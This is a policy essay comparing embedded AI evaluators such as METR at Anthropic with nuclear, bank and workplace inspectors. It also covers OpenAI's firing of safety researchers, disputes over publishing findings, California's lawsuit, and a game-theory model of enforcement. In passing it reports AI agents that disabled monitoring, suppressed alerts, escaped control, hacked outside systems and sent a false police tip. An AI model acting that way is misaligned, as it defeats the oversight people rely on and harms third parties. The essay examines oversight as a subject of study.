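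In May 2018 the Department of Energy narrowed the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access without any change in the law. The department's Order 140.1 allowed officials to withhold drafts and documents from internal deliberations, and treated many lower-hazard facilities as outside the board's oversight. The board objected, and Congress strengthened its right of access in a law passed the following year. The department then replaced the order, but the two agencies also interpreted the new version differently. They eventually agreed on a memorandum covering access to facilities, staff and information. An AI company could narrow an evaluator's access in the same way, by telling employees which documents to hand over, but the evaluator would have no body like Congress to appeal to.

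Conflict among its own members has also weakened the board. In 2018, outside assessors blamed a "divisive and dysfunctional relationship" among them for poor morale and for doubts about whether the board could do its job. Staff satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) lost its quorum in January 2025. It should have five members, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and it needs three for a quorum. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) records that a retirement that month left two. One of them finished his term in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless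 the administration and Congress filled more seats.

The recommendations have never been binding, but the loss would matter because the law requires the Secretary to answer them. The technical staff can still inspect, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that their work on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos was continuing. Before leaving, the acting chairman gave senior officials the authority to require reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. Department officials told GAO that the state of the board did not affect their daily dealings with it, but a board member and officials of the agency worried that the department might take the board's letters less seriously.

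### Examiners in large banks

Infobae reports that when Anthropic announced METR's access, it compared it to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they harm the public. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined process behind them, while METR's six people see "one slice of one company's output".

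The difference in power matters at least as much as the difference in numbers. The Federal Reserve's examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. When they find a weakness, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", or one "requiring immediate attention", which describes the problem and generally sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank then writes a plan, which the supervisors approve and track. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, they can take public enforcement action, impose fines, or limit its growth, dividends and acquisitions.

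The public usually doesn't learn of the early warnings. METR has nearly the opposite powers, since it can publish what it finds but cannot make Anthropic do anything.

#### More attention, less risk

It is hard to tell how much bank examiners help, because they spend the most time on the riskiest banks, and a simple comparison could make supervision appear to cause the risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using differences between the Federal Reserve's twelve districts. Examiners give extra time to the largest banks in each district. If one bank is the third largest in its district and a similar bank is the ninth largest in a district with many larger banks, the first gets more attention because of its location. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, put the extra supervision for a district's five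 largest banks at 15 to 50% more hours.

The banks that got more supervisory attention had about 15 to 25% fewer non-performing loans relative to their lending. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10% drop in earnings volatility. The economists estimated that this made a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The closely supervised banks did not have noticeably lower earnings or slower growth.

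Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) later found that most of the difference appeared in recessions. A sceptic could therefore have learned little from a calm year about whether the examiners were useful. AI inspection may similarly look unnecessary until a model with a serious fault reaches a company's internal systems.

All the economists worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks, so they had some interest in a favourable answer. They also admit that the largest banks in a district might be safer for reasons their data could not capture, such as weaker competition. Their method does not show what supervisors did to reduce the risk, but they suggest that outside attention may give a bank's risk managers more influence over the people who make the loans. If so, METR's presence might help Anthropic's safety staff win arguments, even though METR cannot give orders. But a bank's risk managers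 can warn their colleagues that ignoring the examiners will lead to penalties, and Anthropic's safety staff cannot say the same about METR.

#### Two supervisors for nearly 500 lenders

Stronger evidence comes from the relocation of a regulator's office in the 1980s. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly took deposits and made home loans. In September 1983, one of these banks moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport links. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving, and only two of the eleven who stayed were field supervisors. Those two were responsible for almost 500 thrifts in five states, or nearly 250 each. In the later years of the savings and loan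 crisis, more than three thrifts per supervisor was considered abnormal.

Examinations in the district fell by 28%, and many of those that remained lasted less than a day. Thrifts there were still under the same rules as thrifts elsewhere, but they moved into riskier property lending. The share of their assets in such investments rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at thrifts in other districts, and the gap had passed seven points by the end of 1985. Many had almost no capital to absorb a loss. Thrifts' tangible net worth, a strict measure of capital, averaged less than 1% of assets. If a thrift put an extra 7% of its assets into risky lending and lost 15% of that money, the loss would equal about 1% of its assets.

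In early 1986, the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Enforcement actions rose by 76% from the previous year, and staff sent the Justice Department more than 500 criminal referrals. The thrifts' extra risk-taking stopped growing.

Oil prices could also explain the result, since the district included Texas and Louisiana. To test this, Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil, and found the same pattern. Commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no similar change. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche 2021), adds that weaker oversight made thrifts more likely to fail and made failures more expensive, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

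Thrift examiners checked the books for breaches of the rules but could not ask for corrections. Supervisors visited thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and could press directors to change course. Most of the people who left were supervisors, while the examination staff suffered smaller immediate losses. AI evaluators can judge quality but have no more power to require changes than the examiners did, so the loss of supervisors in Little Rock is not good evidence of what AI evaluators can achieve. The study can't separate the effects of the two jobs, because examinations fell as well.

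The visiting staff of 1986 also made a difference, although they had not worked with these thrifts before. This is encouraging for short inspections by large teams, though risky property loans are much easier to recognise than hidden aims in a model.

#### Strict and lenient supervisors

Bank supervisors may disagree even when they apply the same rules. Federal and state supervisors take turns overseeing some American banks on a schedule set by law, so researchers can compare the two at the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. Under federal supervisors, banks reported more bad loans but held more capital.

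Agarwal and colleagues linked the leniency to higher bank failure rates and lower repayment of government assistance. They attributed the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources. They found no evidence that supervisors were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. Banning AI evaluators from taking jobs at the companies they inspect would therefore not remove every reason for leniency. An evaluator might be lenient with a company because it employs many of their friends, or because they believe its rivals are more reckless.

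State supervisors disputed an earlier version of the study, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent comments to the researchers. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the supervisors objected to some of the data and to two of the four researchers working for the Federal Reserve, whose examiners the study portrayed favorably. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the banks reported different figures under different supervisors.

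#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The review concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's problems as it grew, and did not do enough to make it quickly fix the problems they found. In 2022 they began work on a formal understanding with the bank about its weaknesses, but the bank failed before they finished.

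Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before drawing conclusions. The Fed could have imposed restrictions earlier, but its staff kept collecting evidence. So even an inspector with the power to impose restrictions can fail to use it in time. An AI evaluator with uncertain evidence may also keep collecting more, and the company would have an incentive to ask it to.

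The case also shows that counting an inspector's findings isn't enough to judge whether supervision worked. That depends on how many of the thirty-one findings the bank fixed, and how quickly. The same question applies to OpenAI's unconfirmed patches after the summer pilot.

### Workplaces chosen at random in California

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, can enter workplaces, cite employers for breaking the rules and fine them. Inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that simply comparing the two groups can therefore give highly inaccurate results. But the agency also picked some workplaces in high-risk industries at random for inspection.

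Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, used those random choices as an experiment, comparing 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 matched workplaces that were eligible but not selected. According to the Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title, the researchers looked at how each group changed over time, so a workplace that had always been safer would not distort the result.

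The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries than the others and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival. He also said such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but that figure extrapolates far beyond the 409 workplaces in the study.

The study is good evidence that inspection need not lose companies business, as they often object it will. But AI inspection is more expensive than a visit to a factory. A safety inspector can find an unguarded machine in an afternoon, and the owner can usually fix it without changing the product. If an evaluator finds that a model deceives its users, the company may lose months delaying a release or repeating part of the model's training. The Californian result therefore applies better to checks on routine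 precautions, such as whether monitors are running, than to decisions about whether to release a model.

Random inspections also did not prevent a serious accident at a complicated plant. In August 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A vapour cloud engulfed 19 workers, who all survived, and about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment because of the fire that followed. The US Chemical Safety Board found that Cal/OSHA had made three planned inspections of the refinery since 2006, totalling about 150 hours of inspectors' time, which led to no citations or fines. To find the corrosion inside the pipe, the inspectors would have had to examine the company's records and question its engineers' decisions, and they had far too little time for that. AI companies are more like refineries than like ordinary workshops, which supports giving evaluators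 months on site.

### What carries over to AI companies

The table sets METR's position at Anthropic beside the older inspectorates.

| Inspectors | Presence | Right to enter | Standard they apply | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC residents | At least two per plant, for up to seven years | Federal regulation | Federal safety requirements | The NRC |
| Nuclear weapons safety board | Residents at five of ten sites | Statute | The Department of Energy's safety standards | The Secretary of Energy |
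| Examiners in large banks | Resident teams | Federal law | Banking rules and judgements of risk management | The Federal Reserve |
| Cal/OSHA inspectors | Visits | State law | Workplace safety rules | Cal/OSHA |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic's agreement | None settled; Anthropic's own policy is the nearest | Anthropic |

As the last column shows, every measured benefit in this record, including the one in the Gujarat pollution experiment, came from a system in which an authority could punish the inspected firm. This is the main reason for caution in applying the results to AI companies. METR has no such authority behind it, and the European Commission, which has powers over AI companies, has no examiners working inside them. The 9% drop in injuries at California employers is therefore not a reasonable basis for predicting how much inspection would reduce Anthropic's risks.

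Even without new powers for inspectors, companies could copy the weapons board's most useful feature, the duty to answer findings. This would take little effort and would keep findings from being forgotten when management is busy. Silicon Valley Bank's record suggests adding a deadline for each fix and an outside check that the company has made it. The 2018 order suggests writing the evaluator's access into the contract in enough detail that a company can't narrow it through instructions to its staff.

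Bank examiners do much of their work without an exact rule, so the lack of a settled standard is a smaller obstacle than it seems. They judge whether a bank manages its risks properly, and their expectations change as the industry does. But they can compare a bank with hundreds of others and have seen many fail. METR can compare Anthropic with OpenAI and perhaps two or three other developers, and no company has yet had the catastrophe that evaluators are trying to prevent. The evaluators' judgement therefore deserves less confidence than a bank examiner's, which is another reason for them to show their evidence.

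The small number of companies also makes any effect hard to detect. Suppose five leading developers had 15 serious incidents between them in a year. A 9% reduction from inspection would mean one or two fewer, but chance alone could easily move the total up or down by four. The timing also makes any effect hard to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators after an unusually bad summer. A very bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so if 2027 is calmer, part of the improvement might have happened anyway. Random selection solved this problem in California.

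The number of embedded staff matters less at a nuclear plant, where two people can follow a settled routine and call for help. At Anthropic, six people have to work out what to look for while the company's models improve about twice as fast as before. Krell proposes judging Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable, and treating the current six evaluators' findings as pilot results. METR would first have to hire and train most of the additional evaluators.

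## Political and factional pressure on inspectors

Additional evaluators would learn little if employees were afraid to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak link their dismissal to their contacts with outside evaluators. Inspectors also face pressure from company negotiators who want a say in what inspectors publish, from politicians, and from groups competing to write the audit rules or do the audits.

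### The dismissals at OpenAI

The quarrel grew out of the question of whether to build models that can think for longer without writing down much of their reasoning. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he had permission to discuss this with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Meanwhile, Korbak was dealing with Greenblatt over the Hugging Face investigation, partly on the messaging app Signal.

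On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

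OpenAI has good reason to guard its designs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that a few weeks earlier the authorities had arrested a man for allegedly bugging the company's meeting rooms. An employer that finds disappearing messages to a suspected leaker also cannot check what they contained. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders say that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders deny that OpenAI dismisses anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the violations had happened more than once and were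 not confined to work with an outside evaluation group.

The researchers say they never received a written explanation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. He says "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

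Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information.

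Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is true, because the company hasn't published its evidence. Both may be partly true, since OpenAI may have sincerely been looking for a leak and still have punished people whose work brought them into contact with its main suspect. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, because of OpenAI's record. In 2024, for example, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. But Mowshowitz accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal.

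The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but it signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, though a narrower one than METR wanted. In their open letter, the researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The terms it later gave Apollo make the rules clearer, but mostly by routing contact through the company, which picks the employees Apollo may speak to.

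Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These reports come from people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Apollo or METR could run an anonymous survey that asks employees whether they would tell an evaluator about a serious problem.

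The law gives such employees limited help. *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* (Sherry) describes a 2024 letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and for protection if they went public after that failed. California's SB 53 has since granted part of this. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. It also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report to outside evaluators. An engineer who tells METR about a broken monitor would therefore need some other protection. Legislators could extend the law to cover reports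 to evaluators, and could use California's new register of auditors to decide which ones to include.

### The negotiations over publication

In September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters published its account the following week. METR published its own proposal for access and publication on 14 October, and the next day Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

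The change began before Reuters published its story, so the story can't have caused it, though it may have made the change harder to reverse. The public record doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic disputes part of the account. It told Reuters that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it kept approval rights only over new firms while they learned how its models work. That matches the tiers it announced a few days later. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. It said that it redacts only confidential information and that evaluators are free to disclose major redactions.

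The companies' best argument is that they need to protect trade secrets. Technology companies routinely forbid the firms they work with from sharing confidential information, and a contract that Reuters saw applies the same rule to an evaluator's report. Negotiators have also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work. This would make theft harder, but an engineer would probably say less to an evaluator if a colleague were in the room, especially after the dismissals.

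Companies can influence a report even when they can't veto it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they say nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

Anthropic's share sale gave it conflicting interests in what METR published. Investors were paying partly for research methods that rivals lacked, which gave Anthropic a reason to redact METR's report. But selling shares on a description of its progress that its own evaluator contradicted was legally risky. Anthropic could remove that risk by correcting its filing or by controlling the report. In November it amended the filing and let METR publish its main conclusion, but withheld much of the evidence. With the editorial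 control it had reportedly sought a month earlier, it could have softened the conclusion too.

### Self-policing and the federal government

President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and has signalled that he won't impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. A reasonable argument for this approach is that voluntary promises brought evaluators into Anthropic and OpenAI within about two months, while Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028. If Congress wrote rules in a panic, it might also lock in methods that evaluators will soon want to change. But self-policing leaves evaluators dependent on the goodwill of the president as well as the companies, because White House displeasure is nearly the only penalty for breaking the Accord.

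On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four leaders: the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson; the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael; and the head of the government's personnel office, Scott Kupor. Trump wants the force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. He did not mention evaluators, though they might count as public interest groups.

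Ferguson's two jobs may conflict. His commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating the whole AI industry, while the new force is meant to keep America the world leader in AI. He may hesitate to bring a case that slows a leading company. But he may also be the only member of the force whose staff can demand the companies' records.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A Senate committee can subpoena documents and question witnesses in public, which no evaluator can do, but its members also want attention and votes.

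The federal testing centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the additional task of defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. This role may help it test models, because companies can refuse its requests and are more likely to hand over unreleased models if they see it as an ally. But it also gives the centre a reason to play down the companies' faults.

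### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed agreements with its four evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta argues that this made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. He wants a court to order better monitoring and secure testing, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

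OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The objection has some merit, because Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and he may yet sue it.

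California also has a lot to lose by driving AI companies away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. That risk makes it harder to dismiss the state's suit against OpenAI as an easy political gesture, although suing an unpopular company can help an elected official.

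Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September. He says the company answered his subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face.

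If Bonta's description is right, he got less with a subpoena than METR and Redwood got by invitation, since they could study the agents' raw reasoning. The most likely explanation is that Bonta could ask a court to punish OpenAI, while METR and Redwood could publish an embarrassing report, subject to OpenAI's redactions.

Other plaintiffs, including state officials, are suing AI companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated suits by state attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) brings together Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups against five developers. The plaintiffs in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* object to an alleged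 agreement to slow down, so companies face claims from opposite directions.

| Who is acting | Against whom | Subject | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | OpenAI | Unsafe testing and misleading promises | Sued on 16 November |
| Fifteen other states | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Demanded that OpenAI keep its records |
| Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI | Harm to children and other ChatGPT users | Sued on 14 October |
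| Federal Trade Commission | The whole industry | AI safety | Opened an investigation |
| Four advocacy groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Agents that escaped human control | Sued in November |
| Private plaintiffs | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google | An alleged agreement to slow development | Sued under antitrust law |

### What a lawsuit does to candour

Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, he cites its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a study it published a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. The four advocacy groups rely on press reports of incidents, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. A company that investigates its failures and admits them therefore gives plaintiffs more evidence than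 one that does not investigate.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, the total would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But California courts have also counted one violation for each person misled, and a million misled users would mean $2.5 billion. A lawyer who can't predict the count will probably advise the company to put as little as possible in writing.

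A court could also order Apollo to hand over its notes and drafts, because evaluators' conversations with a company don't normally have the protection that a lawyer's do. If a company shows an evaluator a lawyer's review of an incident, that review might lose its protection. OpenAI therefore has reasons to answer evaluators orally, to have lawyers run its incident reviews, and to keep evaluators' tasks away from anything mentioned in the suit.

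But a company accused of careless monitoring also benefits from independent checks of its monitors. OpenAI's spokesman answered the suit partly by pointing to independent reports the company had published. ITPro describes OpenAI as acting under political pressure when it announced its four evaluators the same week. The suit can't have caused those agreements, because OpenAI had been finalising them since early October. In future, though, legal pressure may lead companies to admit more evaluators but set tighter limits on what they may see and write down.

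The lawsuit could eventually reveal more than any evaluator has. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, in which a court can make each side hand over relevant documents, might produce a fuller account of what happened. The documents could include internal Slack messages, which none of OpenAI's evaluators can read. The 15 states' demand that OpenAI keep its Hugging Face records may help preserve these messages. However, courts often let companies keep such documents confidential, and Myrow warns that a settlement before trial could leave the public with little information.

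American aviation law encourages candour while preserving liability. Congress has barred litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, which makes it safer for airlines to cooperate with its investigators, but courts can still consider the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could keep an evaluator's report out of damages suits but leave the company's logs open to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The evaluator would still have to be able to publish, or the rule would only help companies hide their failures.

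### Who writes the audit rules and who gets the work

Companies also lobby over the laws that will govern inspectors. CNBC reports that Anthropic backed California's two bills on verification bodies and auditors in August, while OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help the bills pass. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer federal requirements but that California could help set "the rules of the road" in the meantime.

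There is a good case for federal rules. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards licensed verification bodies, and Massachusetts is considering independent safety evaluations. A developer facing different rules in each state might need several teams of auditors asking similar questions, when there are barely enough evaluators for one team. Federal officials also know about threats that state officials can't see. The states reply that Congress hasn't passed anything, so a company that wants to wait for a federal law is asking to go without any law for now. California also has more influence than most states, because a court order against a company based there could change how it builds models for everyone.

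The FRONTIER Act has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, so outside inspection is not yet a partisan issue. Fathom, which proposed licensing verification bodies, helped draft the bill. This is ordinary lobbying, but legislators should ask which organisations could meet the licensing conditions and which could not afford to.

Those conditions may decide whether accounting and consulting firms or safety nonprofits get most of the work. The big firms have thousands of staff, established procedures and insurance, and nobody suspects them of wanting to stop AI. They are well suited to checking whether a company's monitors were running on a given day. Safety nonprofits know much more about how a model might deceive its developers, and many don't depend on corporate clients. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field is "not robust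 enough right now", which is a reason to use both. If a rule treated them as interchangeable, a company could hire whichever was more likely to miss its problem.

### The charge that evaluators and safety staff are one circle

David Sacks's complaint about METR's ties to Anthropic is part of a wider charge that evaluators and the companies' safety staff are friends who share fears and give each other jobs. The OpenAI affair gives critics some evidence. The Journal reports that Greenblatt publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, then worked on it under contract to METR, which later hired him. He dealt with Korbak, who was pressing inside OpenAI for METR to have more access. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni worked at Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's evaluators, and Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

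Many of these people also want AI development to slow down. Mowshowitz quotes Wang's rough estimate that 8 to 10% of employees at frontier companies signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. He also quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Critics can fairly ask whether evaluators with such beliefs would be as willing to report that a model is safe as that it is dangerous. To OpenAI's security staff, private messages between campaigning employees and an outside investigator may have looked like a way to get around the company's decisions.

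METR's findings weaken the charge of factional bias. It agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk, but later criticised the reassuring wording of one of the company's reports. Evaluators who wanted to spread alarm probably would not have agreed, and those who wanted to protect Anthropic probably would not have criticised the report. The concern is also shared more widely than critics suggest. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the value of readable reasoning, and their co-authors included leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

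Still, METR has a short public record and could do more to answer the charge. It could bar staff who have campaigned against a particular design from assessing models that use it. It could also invite a well-informed sceptic to review a draft, or ask two teams with different expectations to examine the same evidence.

### Who a partisan inspector would harm

The harm from a biased inspector would depend on which side they took. An evaluator who favoured Anthropic might overlook a fault in Claude that harms its users, and judge OpenAI so harshly that it unfairly lost customers. An evaluator who exaggerated every danger would delay useful products and lead executives to ignore even accurate warnings. Companies would then have a better excuse to shut out honest evaluators.

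Government inspectors could do more damage because they can punish companies. An administration that disliked a company's politics could send it hostile inspectors and go easy on its rivals, much as Congress's committee on the conduct of the Civil War favoured generals who shared its members' views. Evaluators outside government offer some protection because they can publicly contradict an official finding if they have seen the same evidence.

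Employees who talk to inspectors have the most to lose personally. Managers who see an evaluator as a political opponent may treat anyone who helps the evaluator as disloyal, as Korbak and Balesni believe happened to them. An evaluator who sided with management might tell the company's security team about a problem that an engineer had described in confidence.

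## When inspection produces cooperation and when it produces rivalry

If an evaluator betrays an engineer's trust, she will stop talking to evaluators, and her colleagues probably will too. Companies and inspectors also learn from how the other side behaved last time, and their relationship can settle into accountability, rivalry or capture. Under accountability, the company discloses its problems, answers the inspector's findings and fixes what is wrong. Under rivalry, the company hides what it can and the inspector attacks the company. Under capture, the two sides get along only because the inspector has stopped looking hard for problems.

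Capture and accountability look much alike from outside, because inspectors and the company get on well in both cases. To tell them apart, an outsider has to know whether serious problems are found and fixed.

### The enforcement dilemma

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) uses game theory to explain why inspectors and firms often fight when both would gain from cooperating. Scholz had studied two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and its regulator agreed on production changes that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have, at much lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest device the law allowed and ran it as little as it could. As a rough illustration, Scholz put the cooperative outcome at 100 tons less pollution a year for $2 million, and the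 hostile one at 75 tons less for $3 million.

Firms and inspectors each hesitate to cooperate because the other might not. If a firm volunteers a problem, the inspector may use it against the firm. An inspector may overlook small faults while the firm hides large ones, and many American workplace inspectors have told researchers that a firm had fooled them this way.

The table gives invented payoffs for an AI company and an evaluator, ranked in the same order as Scholz's. The company's payoff comes first. "Help" means advising the company and giving it time to fix a problem, and "punish" means using the harshest report or penalty available.

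| | Inspector helps | Inspector punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company discloses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company conceals | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The inspector receives a payoff of 4 for punishing a company that discloses, because the company has done the inspector's work and the inspector also gets credit for being tough.

Suppose the company and the inspector meet only once. If the company expects help, it gets 4 by concealing and 3 by disclosing. If it expects punishment, it gets 1 by concealing and 0 by disclosing. It therefore conceals either way. The inspector's payoffs mirror the company's, so the inspector punishes whether the company discloses or conceals. Each gets 1, although both would have gotten 3 if the company had disclosed and the inspector had helped.

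### Meeting again

Most inspectors and companies expect to meet more than once. Let *w* be the weight that a company puts on the next round compared with this one. Scholz defines it as the product of how much the company values a payoff in the next round and the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose each side cooperates until the other breaches, and then never cooperates again.

A company that always discloses gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). A company that conceals gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Disclosure is at least as good when

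3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + *w*,

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/3. The inspector has the same threshold.

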